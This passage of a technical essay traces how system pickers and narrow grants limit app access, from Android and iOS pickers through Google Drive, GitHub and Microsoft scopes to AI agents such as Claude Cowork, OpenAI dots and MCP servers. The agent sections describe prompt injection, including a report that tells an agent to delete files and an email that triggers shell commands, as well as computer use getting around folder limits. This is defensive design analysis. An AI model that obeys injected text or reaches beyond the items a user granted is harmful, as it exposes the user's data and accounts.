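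Google responded with another store policy, announced on April 15, 2026. Apps built for Android 17 or later may request `READ_CONTACTS` only if the picker can't support one of their core functions, and developers have to explain why. Google says that apps that need contacts only for invitations or file sharing normally shouldn't have the permission, but backup tools and friend-matching services normally can have it. Friend matching is a significant exception because it allows a social network to read the details of people who have never used the network.

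The declaration form also lists AI assistants that need contacts to carry out spoken or written commands. Being listed doesn't guarantee approval, since the form lists invitations as well.

Google has published two start dates for this policy. Its help page and July 2026 timeline give October 28, 2026, but another version of the timeline gives January 27, 2027. In that version, a location rule also moves from August 2026 to the same January date, so Google probably postponed several changes together. If so, the contacts rule is not yet in force in early December 2026.

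The January version also requires apps that target Android 17 to use an Android location button when they need a precise location only once or occasionally. Roesner and colleagues proposed such a button in 2012, but Google can require it of any developer who wants to be in its store.

### Apple's pickers and lists of allowed items

iOS also has system pickers for photos, contacts and documents. Apple explained in 2024 that a separate process draws them, so a picker can appear on the screen alongside an app without the app being able to read it. Only the selected information goes to the app, and the user sees no permission prompt. With the document picker, a developer can ask for either a copy of the file or access to the original. iOS 18, released in 2024, added a picker for financial transactions from sources such as Apple Card.

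Some apps need the same items repeatedly, and opening a picker each time would be tedious. iOS can instead keep a list of the items an app is allowed to use. Since 2020, users have been able to give an app a limited photo library containing only the pictures on its list. Android 14 added a similar choice for apps that request the whole library, according to Google.

iOS 18 introduced this arrangement for contacts. When an app requests access to the address book, iOS first asks whether to share contacts at all and then offers limited or full access, according to WWDC Notes, a collection of notes on Apple's developer conference. The app then reads contacts through the usual programming interface. With limited access, it finds only the people the user has chosen.

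Opening the phone's settings to add each new person to the list would be inconvenient. Apple's *Meet the Contact Access Button* (2024) presents a control that developers can place in their own search screens. If the user types "Sam" and the app has no access to Sam, the button shows Sam as a search result, which the user can tap to share that contact. The button closely resembles the access control gadgets of 2012. The app can also open a larger picker, where the user can change the list without leaving the app.

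A list of this kind starts with a permission prompt, but the user chooses what goes on it. Popular Science's *Stop iPhone apps from accessing all your contacts in iOS 18* notes that new contacts stay off the list until the user adds them. Lists are likely to grow, because people add contacts in the course of using the app but must go back to the list to remove them. The set of files a Flatpak program can access tends to grow in much the same way. How fast the lists grow depends on whether people prune them, which only a study of phones in everyday use could measure.

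Pickers and lists leave an app with different access after the user has finished choosing:

| What the user provides | Example | What the app can read a month later | How the access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy | A photo that an app imports with Android's `ACTION_GET_CONTENT` | The photo as it was | The app deletes its copy. |
| Access to one item | A lease opened with `ACTION_OPEN_DOCUMENT`, if the app keeps its permission | The current lease | The app gives up the permission, or something revokes it. |
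| A place on an allowed list | A contact shared under limited access in iOS 18 | The current details of everyone on the list | The user removes the contact or turns off access. |

Android's Contact Picker grants access to selected data, but in practice it works like a copy, because the app saves the data and the grant soon expires. A copy is the least intrusive choice for something that will change, such as a draft or a home address. For a fixed item, such as a passport scan, a copy gives away nearly everything, and the user can't take it back.

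### Inviting three people to dinner

Suppose someone wants to use a dinner-planning app to invite three friends by email. The address book has 500 contacts, each with eight fields: name, mobile number, work number, email address, home address, employer, job title and birthday.

| Method | Contacts exposed | Field values exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the address book | 500 | 4,000 |
| An iOS allowed list containing the three friends | 3 | 24 |
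| Android's Contact Picker, requesting email addresses | 3 | 6 |
| The share sheet | 0 | 0 |

With full access, the app can read 4,000 values when it needs only three addresses. It can also read contacts that the user adds later, such as a new doctor. The other 497 people aren't involved in the dinner, and they have no say in whether the app gets their home addresses.

The Contact Picker reduces this to three names and three email addresses. Google's sample code also reads an internal ID for each contact, which the table leaves out. The reduction depends on the developer requesting only email addresses, because an app that requested all eight fields could receive 24 values. The older `ACTION_PICK` would have given the app a whole contact each time, so three selections would also have exposed 24 values.

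The share sheet exposes no contacts to the dinner app. The app writes the invitation, the user opens it in a mail app, and the mail app supplies the addresses. But the dinner app has no record of who received the invitation, so it can't match replies to guests or send a reminder. Google accepts either the picker or the share sheet as a replacement for full access.

The difference between how much data an app can get through a list and through a picker grows with use. After 12 dinners with three new guests each, the iOS list would contain 36 people, and the app could read 288 current values about them, including any home address changed since the dinner. An app that saved every result from Android's Contact Picker would have 72 values, some out of date.

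## Choosing cloud documents and connected services, 2014 to 2026

On a phone or desktop computer, the operating system can enforce a grant because it controls the storage that holds the file. A document in Google Drive is on Google's servers, and the program that needs it may run on another company's servers, so the user's device can't enforce the grant. The service that stores the document has to record the grant and check it whenever the program makes a request.

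Services usually record a grant as a token, an entry in an access list, or both. A token is a string of characters that the program sends with each request to prove it has access. An access-list entry names the program, the item and the permitted operations. Either can stay valid after the user closes the browser, so the program may read a document while its owner is away.

### Sandstorm's powerbox, step by step

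Sandstorm confines web applications much as CapDesk confined caplets. Each document or calendar is a separate grain, an isolated copy of an application with its own data, and it starts with no connection to other grains or the outside world. A grain may need a connection, as when a meeting planner has to add events to its user's calendar, and Sandstorm's documentation describes how it gets one.

1. The planner's web page sends Sandstorm a descriptor of the interface it can use, such as one compatible with version 2 of Google Calendar's. It adds a label, "your calendar, for adding events".
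2. Sandstorm shows the user the matching options. A calendar application can offer read-only and full access separately, so the user may choose the permissions as well as the calendar.
3. The user picks one, and the page receives a claim token that works only in the user's current session.
4. The planner's server exchanges the claim token for an access token, which doesn't expire, and stores it.
5. The planner sends requests to the calendar through Sandstorm, with the access token attached.
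6. The user can later find the connection under its label and revoke it.

The access token works like a capability. Sandstorm ignores the server name in the planner's requests and uses only the token to decide where to send them. If someone caused the planner to name a different server, its requests would still go to the calendar the user picked. This prevents the confused deputy problem that Hardy's compiler had.

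Sandstorm can also revoke a connection automatically. Suppose a colleague connects a calendar to a shared planner and later loses access to the planner. Without automatic revocation, the colleague could still influence the planner through the calendar. The planner can therefore specify which permissions the colleague must keep for the connection to last.

The powerbox also handles ordinary web interfaces, including those of services outside Sandstorm. Because the descriptor specifies an interface and not a company, the planner can request a calendar without specifying whether it belongs to Google or to another Sandstorm application. A helper called *powerbox-http-proxy* routes an existing application's web requests through the powerbox, although developers still have to add a script to the application's pages and make the application trust the helper's security certificate. A grain can also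 request general network access, which is much broader than access to one calendar.

A single selection can also give other people access. In Sandstorm's Collections application, a user groups related grains by clicking "Add grain" and picking one. The collection can then offer that grain to everyone who shares it (Sandstorm, 2016). In the earlier SCoopFS, choosing a file also gave another person access to it, but users named the recipient each time.

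This works only for applications that run on Sandstorm. The company did not last as a business, and its founder says Cloudflare and another company each offered to buy it for $0. The founder took a job at Cloudflare and kept Sandstorm as an open-source project, which the company announced in early 2017.

### Signing in, consenting and selecting

Larger services mostly use OAuth, a standard that lets a program use part of someone's account without learning the password. Suppose Mei keeps her household budget in Google Drive and wants a charting program to read it. Google may ask her to choose an account, consent to a scope and select a file, but only selecting the file identifies the budget.

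Choosing an account determines which Drive the program will use, which matters if Mei has one account for work and another for home. Signing in with that account tells the program who she is but doesn't give it access to her files. Sandstorm's developers had to consider both sign-in and data access, because people already logged in with Google or GitHub and applications might later need data from those services.

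A scope is a named class of access. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* explains that the `drive` scope lets a program see, download and delete everything in the user's Drive, and add or remove people who have access to files. The `drive.file` scope covers only files that the user opens or creates with the program. Even after Mei consents to `drive.file`, the program can open an existing file of hers only once she selects it, usually in Google's file chooser, the Google Picker.

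A program can show the same Picker even when it already has much more access. Google lets web programs combine the Picker with broader scopes such as `drive.readonly`, which allows them to read every file. Google's sample code for web developers requests `drive.metadata.readonly`. Before Mei picks anything, a program with that scope can see the titles of all her files, how she organizes them, and the email addresses of the people she shares them with. Desktop and mobile programs can use the Picker only with `drive.file`.

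### From Mei's selection to a later request

Google's instructions for desktop and mobile programs describe how a program gets access to the file a user selects. The charting program opens Google's authorization page in Mei's browser, requests `drive.file` and turns on the Picker with `trigger_onepick=true`. Mei signs in, consents, browses her files and confirms the budget as her selection. Google then sends her browser back to the program with the budget's file ID and an authorization code.

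The program exchanges the code for an access token. It sends the token and the file ID to Drive's programming interface, and Google returns the budget. If the program asked for offline access at the start, it also gets a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without involving Mei. The program could fetch the latest version of the budget next month, for example, while she is on holiday.

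The file ID only names the budget, as an Android content address does, and another program couldn't use it to open the file. Google ties the grant to the program Mei used. In a developers' discussion, *drive.file scope* (Wells, 2019), Steven Bazyl explained that each new token therefore covers every file the user has selected for that program so far. If Mei picks the budget in January and a tax return in March, a token issued in April will open both.

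A picker can name a file without giving a program access to it, as a mistake described in the same discussion shows. Faustino Rodriguez, a developer, built a picker that returned the ID of whatever file the user selected, but Drive reported "File not found" for every ID. The code that opened the Picker lacked the program's project number, which Google needed to give the program access. Adding the number fixed the problem. Yan_Zexuan posted similar code, also without the number, in *How to download file from google drive with drive.file scope?*, and was wrongly told that selecting a file in the Picker does not let a program download it.

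On the web, the Picker appears inside the program's own page, so Mei's whole file list is displayed next to code that isn't allowed to read it. Eric Koleda of Google told Wells and the other developers that the Picker therefore relies on Google's sign-in cookie as well as the program's token. If the token were enough, a developer could imitate the Picker's requests and obtain the list. Because the Picker needs the cookie, it failed for Rodriguez when the browser blocked third-party cookies.

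Google (2024) announced a way for a program to open the Picker with particular files already displayed. This is convenient if Mei has pasted a link to the budget into the program, because she has already indicated which file she means. But the program could also take the file ID from a document that a stranger sent her. The program would then choose the file and Mei would only confirm it, as with the default paths that Seaborn ruled out.

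With `drive.file`, the Picker still meets the test for a powerbox, although a consent screen comes first. After consenting, Mei must still select each existing file before the program can open it. capOS, a proposed operating system design, describes this combination as an attempt at a powerbox and recommends instead a chooser that returns a capability limited to certain operations. Google's scope has no read-only version, so Mei's charting program can edit or delete the budget even though it only needs to read it.

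### What a selected folder includes

Mei might select her Budgets folder so that she doesn't have to pick each year's file. On macOS and Flatpak, this would give the program access to everything inside. Google documents a setting that lets users select folders, but doesn't explain there whether the program can then access the files inside. Koleda wrote in 2019 that `drive.file` gives no access to files within a selected folder. A developer later reported the same thing in *Selecting a folder in the Google Picker with the drive.file scope* and objected that the user was clearly trying to share the contents.

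Google's release notes up to April 2026 list no change to this rule. So the program probably gets access to the folder itself and any files the program creates there, but not to the budgets already inside or those that Mei adds later without using the program.

This prevents a grant from growing whenever someone adds a file to a folder, but it also gives developers a reason to request much more access. The workaround suggested in the developer's discussion was to request the full `drive` scope, which would give a program that needed 12 budgets access to every file Mei has.

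### Choosing repositories on GitHub

GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, lets people choose which repositories an app can access when they install it. A repository is the collection of files that make up a software project, and a GitHub App is an outside program that works with repositories. The app's developer decides which permissions it requests, such as writing comments on reported bugs. GitHub shows these permissions to the person installing the app, who chooses whether to grant them for all repositories or only selected ones.

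Pressing Install approves the permissions and the selected repositories together. The app can also read every public repository on GitHub, and it automatically gains access to any repository it creates.

People can install an app on their personal accounts without anyone else's approval, unless a company manages the account. In an organization, owners can install apps. A repository's administrator can also install an app there if the owners allow it and the app doesn't request organization-wide or repository-administration permissions. Other members can select repositories and send a request, but the app gets no access until an owner approves it.

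Installing an app on GitHub gives it access to an account's or organization's repositories. Authorizing the app lets it act on a particular user's behalf and use account information such as email addresses. A user can do either without the other, so someone who has only authorized an app hasn't selected any repositories for it.

### Microsoft's selected permissions

Microsoft's equivalent is mainly a tool for administrators. It covers SharePoint, where organizations keep shared files, and OneDrive, where employees keep their own. A program with the `Files.Read.All` scope gets access as soon as an administrator consents. With other scopes, such as `Files.SelectedOperations.Selected`, consent alone gives no access. Someone must also assign the program a role, such as read or write, on a specific file or folder, and the program must obtain a token containing the scope.

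Microsoft requires the extra assignment because broad scopes don't fit SharePoint's older system of permissions on individual sites and files. Administrators approve the program in general, and the people who manage each site or file decide whether to give it access. But assigning access also requires considerable authority, and there is no picker for it.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026) describes how an administrator gives a program write access to a single folder, called Critical Info. The administrator runs commands to find the identifiers of the document library, the folder and the program, then assigns the permission. SharePoint hides the site's other folders and libraries from the program. The program also can't search for the site, so its developer may have to write the site's identifier into the code.

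A grant on a SharePoint folder covers the files inside it. When a program requests a file, Microsoft's servers check for a grant on that file or on something that contains it, so a folder grant should also cover files added later. A program acting for a signed-in user can reach only what both it and the user may access. A program can also run with no user present, which Microsoft considers riskier. An administrator can remove a single grant or withdraw consent to the scope, which disables all the grants that depend on it.

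Microsoft has a separate preview permission that works much more like a powerbox. According to Merill's *Files.ReadWrite.Selected*, it gives a program access for several hours to a file the user selects. This would suit a single editing session better than a token that lasts until someone revokes it. However, the permission supports only work and school accounts, and only file handlers, which are programs that open particular types of file from within Office 365.

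| Service | Who selects the item? | What else does access require? | What can the program reach later without another selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandstorm | The user | Nothing | New events in a chosen calendar |
| Google Picker with `drive.file` | The user | The user's consent to the scope | Files the program creates |
| GitHub App | The installer, often an organization's owner | Approval of the app's permissions | Repositories the app creates |
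| Microsoft's selected scopes | Usually an administrator | Consent to the scope and a suitable token | New files in a chosen folder |

### Describing one item without a chooser

OAuth scopes are short names, so they are poor at expressing a request such as "pay this shop €40 once". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a 2023 standard by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, added a field called `authorization_details` that can hold a structured description of the request. In the standard's payment example, the description includes the amount, currency and recipient. The bank shows these details to the user for consent, and its servers enforce them when the program makes the payment.

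A document service could use the same field for Mei's budget:

```json
{
  "type": "example_document",
  "identifier": "budget-2026",
  "actions": ["read"]
}
```

This request is narrower than anything `drive.file` can express, because it covers one file and permits only reading. But the program has to know the file's identifier to write the request. If it does, Mei sees a precise permission prompt about a file the program chose. If it doesn't, the service has to show her a screen where she can select the budget, and the service then has to add her choice to the grant. The standard allows this but doesn't supply a chooser.

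Programs also need to know which descriptions a service accepts. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that the standard provides no way to discover this, so developers and services have to agree on it separately. The draft would let programs look up the accepted types and learn what was missing from a rejected request.

### Why programs still request everything

Some programs, such as command-line tools, have no obvious place to show a picker. In *Google Drive builtin app verification*, a developer of DVC, a command-line tool for managing data, wrote that Google wanted the tool to move from `drive` to `drive.file`. The developer thought it reasonable to let users choose which folders to share, but doubted that a tool without a graphical interface could offer a file chooser. A developer of rclone, which copies files between storage services, replied that rclone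 supports `drive.file` but can then use only files it created. This is an advantage for backups, because rclone can't touch anything else. Google now has a browser-based Picker for desktop programs, so lacking a window is a weaker reason not to offer a picker, although developers still have to add it.

Older protocols can also rule out narrow access. Many mail programs read messages through IMAP, for which Google offers only one scope. That scope covers the whole mailbox and allows permanent deletion. Gmail add-ons have narrower scopes that apply to the message the user is viewing, but a developer may have to rebuild the program as an add-on to use them.

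Google uses its review process to make broad access less attractive. According to Google's *OAuth Verification Request Acknowledgement* (2025), programs need no approval for `drive.file`, but those that request restricted scopes such as `drive` must pass an outside security assessment every year. Google doesn't grant exceptions based on a preference for a different interface. It argues that selecting files gives users more control and that requests for access to a whole drive may put them off.

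The cost of assessment changes what developers request. Akeeba, which makes backup software for websites, gave up its broad scope to avoid expenses that it would have passed on to customers. Its standard connection then stopped working with shared drives. Customers who needed those drives could restore the feature by registering their own private connection to Google with the broad scope. Such a connection needs no verification or outside assessment as long as it serves no more than 100 accounts.

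Small developers have complained about the same expense. Grear (2021), in *Google Picker after drive.readonly goes restricted*, wrote that a free add-on couldn't justify thousands in verification fees. A large company can more easily pay for a yearly assessment and keep its broad access, so the fees put the most pressure on developers with the least money, whether or not their programs pose the greatest risk.

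Synchronization is a better reason for broad access. A program that backs up a whole drive has to find new and changed files while the user is away, and nobody would want to select each one. Google allows restricted scopes for backup and synchronization, for some productivity and educational programs, and for security tools that report how people share files. Programs that synchronize only some files may not need restricted scopes. Paragon, which provides synchronization to other software companies, tells developers that `drive.file` is enough if they synchronize only files selected in the Picker.

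Search is harder to reconcile with selection, because people search when they don't know which file they need. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, connects its Rovo search and chat tools to Google Drive. Atlassian's *When users connect to Google Drive, there should be more control* lists the permissions users must accept in full to connect Drive to Rovo, including permission to edit and delete all their Drive files and permanently delete calendars. An Atlassian employee wrote there that the permissions are often too invasive, that company administrators often block them, and that users should perhaps be able to limit access to a folder.

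Rovo has to read a drive's files to search them, but it also has permission to delete them, which search doesn't require. Limiting Rovo to read access would remove much of the danger without making the search any worse. Limiting it to one folder would also keep it from reading the other files, but it would miss answers stored elsewhere.

Microsoft's selected permissions have a similar problem. In a comment on a Microsoft (2024) developer blog, Michal Kubis reported that the company's search interface didn't work with `Sites.Selected` alone. After Kubis added permission to read all sites, searches covered every site instead of only the selected ones. The Google Picker avoids this when a person searches, because the program receives only the file that person selects. A program that searches on its own needs access to the search results before anyone has selected a file. AI agents can search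 this way through a Drive connection that Google previewed in April 2026.

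## Handing agents chosen files, contacts and accounts, 2024 to 2026

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps toward a user's goal, using tools such as a file reader or a mail program. An agent that arranges a dinner might need a document, a few email addresses and the date of a free evening. Some products let the user share little more than those items, while others ask the user to connect the entire accounts that hold them.

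How well a user's selection protects everything outside it depends on where the product enforces it. Ordinary software can check each file request and refuse any outside the selection. A product can instead tell the model what to leave alone, but then the limit holds only as long as the model follows that instruction. This is risky because of prompt injection, where an agent follows text in material it reads as if the text were an instruction from its user.

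*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four agents that people run on their own computers, including the popular OpenClaw. These agents' models get instructions on how to behave from text files, which usually include warnings about attacks. Only the model applies these instructions, so text that arrives later can override them. All four also put trusted instructions and untrusted material, such as web pages, into the same context, which is the text the model uses to determine its next step.

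Telling such an agent to "use only the dinner folder" therefore designates the folder but doesn't block access to others, just as passing two filenames to `cp` doesn't block its access to other files.

### From one file to a whole account

Users of current agents can select items of very different sizes.

| What the user selects | Example | What the agent can then reach | What enforces the limit |
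|---|---|---|---|
| An attached file | A PDF added to a chat in a web browser | A copy of the file | The browser, whose file dialog gives the page only that file |
| A working folder | A folder connected to Claude Cowork | Everything in the folder | Claude's desktop app |
| A cloud document | A file chosen in the Google Picker with `drive.file` | That file, and files the program creates | Google's servers |
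| A repository | Selected repositories for a GitHub App | Those repositories, public ones, and any the app creates | GitHub's servers |
| A site | A saved login that an OpenAI Dot uses | Whatever the user can do there when signed in | The site, which treats the agent as the user |
| A whole account | Gmail connected to ChatGPT | The mailbox, within the permissions the user approved | Google's servers |

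In every row, something other than the model enforces the outer limit, but the limits vary widely in how much access they allow. If a user connects a mailbox so the agent can find one friend's address, Google will also let the agent's software read ten years of mail. Only the product's own checks and the model's judgment restrict the agent to that address.

Attaching a file in a browser is already a small powerbox, and the agent can't damage the original because it has a copy. But the attachment adds to the agent's existing access without restricting it. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents that companies build in ChatGPT can draw on connected apps, memory and sometimes a Slack channel as well as attached files.

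### Folders in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. The user connects folders through the Claude desktop app, and Claude can then read, change and create files in them.

Anthropic moved new Cowork tasks for individual subscribers to its own servers on October 6, 2026. Each session runs in a temporary environment that can't reach the user's home network. When a task needs a local file, Claude fetches a copy of that one file through the desktop app, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. The app must be open, and the file must be in a connected folder. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, software checks each local file or tool against the user's permissions before the session can use it.

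For these file requests, the folder picker is a powerbox. Claude has no access to a folder until the user connects it, and an injected instruction can't make the desktop app open another folder.

Anthropic says that in a version of the app that companies run with models on other providers' platforms, administrators can list the folders users may attach and mark some as read-only. The app works out where a path leads before comparing it with the list, so a link or a `..` can't be used to reach files outside the allowed folders. On Windows, only the user can attach a network drive, through the folder picker. Anthropic calls this "a security boundary".

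The same documentation warns administrators not to list the home folder, because it holds login keys and the startup files that Flatpak programs with home access could also change. Marking the folder read-only stops Claude from changing it in Cowork but not in the app's programming sessions. Shell commands in those sessions can also read files outside the listed folders unless administrators hide those files, and on Windows the list doesn't restrict shell commands at all.

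Cowork can also reach the user's files through computer use, a feature that lets Claude click and type on the user's screen. Claude asks before using each application, but through an approved one it can open, change or delete files in folders the user never connected. Computer use also bypasses Cowork's normal requirement for permission before permanently deleting a file. The folder picker is therefore not a powerbox for any file that Claude can open by clicking.

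Connected accounts have separate settings. A connector links Claude to a service such as Gmail, and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes four settings for each tool in a connector: always allow, needs approval, always ask, and blocked. A user could set the tool that sends email to "always ask" and block the one that deletes it. These settings apply to tools, so they can't limit Claude to one message or one contact. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may be able to get the same information through a different tool without asking. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the setting restricts a permission, but the agent's authority may be larger.

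### OpenAI's Dots and connected accounts

OpenAI introduced Dots on September 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot is an assistant in ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations, using its own computer and any apps the user connects. The user chooses what it may do on its own.

To connect an app in ChatGPT, the user picks the app, signs in, reviews the permissions and authorizes them with the provider. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* advises selecting the account that already has access to the necessary information. For a calendar shared by someone else, OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* says to connect the Microsoft account that can already open it, so even a user who wants help with only one calendar selects an account.

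ChatGPT's own permission settings for connected apps determine when it can read from an account or act in it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* states that these settings do not change the access the provider has granted. If a user tells ChatGPT to ask before sending mail, the access Google has granted stays the same. A fault in OpenAI's check would expose everything that grant covers, but a narrower grant would limit the exposure.

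OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists Custom Rules, in which users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. Injected text should be less likely to get past a separate check than to override an instruction in the agent's own context. But if the check also relies on a language model, injected text may mislead that model too.

Since December 2, 2026, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with saved logins. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the dot asks to sign in, the user checks the site's address and approves, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI says that with the password manager 1Password, the model never sees the password.

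Hiding the password prevents the model from repeating it to an attacker, but the browser is still signed in as the user. A dot that logs in to a restaurant site to book a table may also be able to see old bookings and cancel future ones. The user's approval is a permission prompt, because the dot proposed the site. It also covers everything the dot does there until the session ends, which could be long after the booking.

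Other agents connect accounts in much the same way. Sesame (2026) offers personal agents that can search all of a user's Gmail and contacts, view shared calendars, and create, change or delete events. The agents need the user's approval to send an email.

If several people use the same agent, an account connected to it is exposed to all of them. ClickUp's *Use AI tools from personal connections* warns that if an employee adds a personal Gmail account to an agent in this workplace software, anyone who can use the agent can search the employee's email and trigger actions through the account. They can do this without seeing the login details. Adding a document to a shared collection in Sandstorm also gives other people access, but the person adding it means to share it, whereas someone who connects Gmail to get help with email may not realize that colleagues can now search it.

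### What the Model Context Protocol enforces

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools for tasks such as reading files or searching a mailbox, and the agent's application connects to it as a client. Two features of the protocol resemble parts of a powerbox.

Roots, the first of these, let a client send a server a list of folder addresses, such as `file:///home/leo/Dinner`, to show where it should work. Under the 2025 versions of the specification, servers should respect these boundaries, but the protocol can't enforce them. A server on the user's computer opens files through the operating system, and the request never passes through the client. Anthropic notes that the local servers bundled with Cowork's plugins run with the same permissions as any other program the user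 starts. Such a server could open the user's tax return even if it is outside the listed folders.

Roots act as a grant of access only if something else confines the server. A sandbox could limit the server to the listed folders, much as Flatpak limits a program's view of the disk. For the arrangement to be a powerbox, the user would also have to select those folders, since a client can fill in the list by itself.

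In June 2025, MCP added elicitation, which lets a server ask the user a question in the middle of a task. The client shows a short form, which the user can complete, decline or cancel, and the server receives simple values such as text, numbers or a choice from a list. If a server asks which calendar to use and the user picks "Personal", the server receives the word "Personal", but its access to that calendar doesn't change. The form looks very much like Sandstorm's powerbox but works like an ordinary file dialog, which returns the user's choice without granting access to it.

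A November 2025 revision of MCP let servers send the user to a web page, for example to sign in, without passing what the user enters there through the client. A server could use this to open a real picker such as Google's. Google would then create and enforce the grant, and MCP would only direct the user to the page. Servers that follow a newer revision, dated July 28, 2026, may handle roots and elicitation differently.

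Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) describes a further problem with connecting several servers. If a client connects to one server for files, one for email and one for shell commands, the model can use every tool from all three, so a malicious email can trigger a shell command. The protocol doesn't record that a request came from the mailbox and should have access only to mail tools.

### Capability negotiation and delegation

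In January 2026, the code-security company Semgrep proposed that agents communicating with each other through the A2A protocol should request access for each task instead of keeping whatever access their connections allow.

In Semgrep's example, a user asks for a summary of first-quarter reports. The agent requests short-term permission to read and list files in `/reports/2025-Q1/` and states its purpose. The server checks the request against its policy and returns a token limited to that folder, those operations and that period. Every later tool call must include the token's identifier. When one report contains an instruction to delete all files, the agent tries to obey, and the server refuses because the token doesn't cover deletion.

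This would limit the damage from an injection that arrives after the agent has made its request. But the agent writes the request, so an earlier injection could make it ask for more. Semgrep mentions that a human approval screen could show the purpose, but that screen would be a permission prompt. Semgrep doesn't propose a chooser, so its proposal is a least-authority scheme rather than a powerbox.

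Semgrep's plan would also take time to protect anyone, because servers would start rejecting calls without a token only in the last of its three migration phases. In the first two, a client without a token can still use its ambient authority.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity, has a group working on how people delegate access to agents and how agents delegate to each other. Alan Karp, one of the developers of Polaris, edits the group's early draft on the problem. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, proposes that services require proof that a request is authorized, rather than proof of who is making it. It distinguishes delegation from impersonation, in which an agent uses its owner's login. The owner can't cut off an impersonating agent without changing the login, and the service's records can't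 show whether the owner or the agent acted.

Under the group's model, a grant identifies the agent, the person it acts for, the resource, the permitted actions and any conditions. An agent can pass part of its grant to a second agent but can't pass on more than it has. The service checks every grant in the chain when it receives a request.

Bucci and colleagues also point out that if a grant covers many items, the agent still has to name the one it wants in each request. This separates designation from authority again and makes confused deputy attacks possible. In Semgrep's example, the token for a folder of reports would let an injected instruction in one report send the agent to any of the others. Bucci and colleagues propose that the agent create a narrower grant for the single item and use that one. Semgrep's proposal includes an operation for narrowing a token to one file, but its example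 reads the report with the token for the whole folder.

In *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, Zagidulin and Caballero (2026) compare existing systems against this model. They argue that agents can't keep secrets, because a clever prompt may extract them, so a more predictable component should hold the keys and use them on the agent's behalf. They also found that a service can learn of a revocation only by contacting or hearing from the system that records it, so some of the systems rely on short expiry times. The working group agreed on the draft on November 17, 2026, but the foundation's steering committee has not yet approved it.

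These drafts cover what happens to a grant after someone has made it, but they don't specify how a person would pick the document. In *Comparing capability systems*, a mailing-list discussion he started, Karp (2026) wrote that the group hadn't discussed user interfaces, "but we certainly should".

### Familiar and capOS

In the same discussion, Mark Miller mentions Familiar, a project that does start with the interface. It is the unfinished user interface of Endo, which runs JavaScript programs in isolation. Miller groups it with CapDesk and SCoopFS. In such interfaces, people refer to items by names they chose, as Polaris users did with their pets, and revoking a grant normally also revokes any access the recipient passed on.

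Endo hosts guest programs in confined processes. When a guest requests a reference to something, the request goes to the user, who has to answer it through a private channel that the guest can't use. This is close to a powerbox, because the guest gets access only through the user's answer.

kriskowal, in *Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, planned an AI agent on this basis. It would run in the background without a window, request capabilities from the user and save the ones it received. When the language model wrote code, the agent would submit it as a request that the user could see before it ran. Choosing a document is easy for most people, but reading a program to judge whether it is safe is not. The confinement would therefore have to do most of the work, by making sure that code the user approved carelessly could reach only what the user had already supplied.

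capOS goes further toward a conventional picker, but only on paper. capOS's *Standard App Capabilities (AppData, Powerbox, Attenuated Sharing)* specifies a `FilePicker` with separate functions for choosing a file, several files or a folder. The program says whether it wants to read or to read and write. After the user's choice, it receives a new reference to the file with only the matching operations. A program with a read-only reference would have no write operation to call, so an injected instruction to alter the file would fail without any check on the user's identity.

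The design extends a part of capOS that already gives each session a set of capabilities at login. It still lacks the read-only references and, more seriously, a trusted display, without which a program could draw a fake picker. The interim suggestion is a text-based picker inside the system's shell.

Like Roesner and colleagues' design, the proposal requires a picker that the requesting program can't operate. This matters more for a computer-use agent than for a text editor, because the agent routinely clicks other programs' buttons.

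| Design | Status in December 2026 | Who selects the item? | Is it a powerbox? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork's folder picker | Shipped | The user | Yes, for file requests that the desktop app checks |
| Endo's Familiar | Prototype | The user, in answer to a request | Nearly |
| capOS's `FilePicker` | Proposal | The user | It would be, with a trusted display |
| Semgrep's capability negotiation | Proposal | The agent | No |
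| The foundation's delegation drafts | Proposal | Whoever delegates, by unspecified means | No |

### One dinner invitation

Suppose Leo wants an agent to prepare an invitation for three friends. His document "Dinner plan" contains the menu, his address and a reminder that one guest, Sam, can't have grapefruit because of a medicine. Leo has 2,000 documents in his cloud storage, 500 contacts and four calendars, one of them for work.

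A system with a powerbox for each kind of item could create the grants in this table.

| What Leo selects | Permitted operations | When the grant ends | What connecting the whole account could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dinner plan | Read | When the draft is ready, or after an hour | 2,000 documents |
| Three contacts | Read names and email addresses | At once, because the agent receives a copy | 500 contacts, including home addresses and birthdays |
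| His personal calendar | See which evenings are free in the next two weeks; create one event | When the event exists, or after a day | Every event in four calendars, possibly with the power to change or delete them |
| No mailbox | None; the agent returns a draft to Leo | Not applicable | All of Leo's mail, possibly with the power to send more |

The agent can write an invitation without access to a mailbox. It receives one document, the names and email addresses of three people, and the times when Leo is busy, but not the reasons.

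Leo could partly do this with current products. He could attach the document to a chat, type the three names and addresses, look up a free evening himself and paste the draft into an email. The agent would then have no continuing access to anything. This is manageable for one dinner, but someone who arranges meetings all day would soon connect the calendar, which often requires granting access to the whole account.

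The expiry times in the table don't erase what the agent has already read, and agents increasingly have memories. OpenAI says that information from connected Google apps may help personalize ChatGPT if the user has turned memory on. Cowork shares its memory with ordinary chats. Leo could turn memory off before starting the task, but if he didn't, information about Sam's medicine could stay in the agent's memory long after the grant for the document had ended.

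### A malicious recipe in the dinner plan

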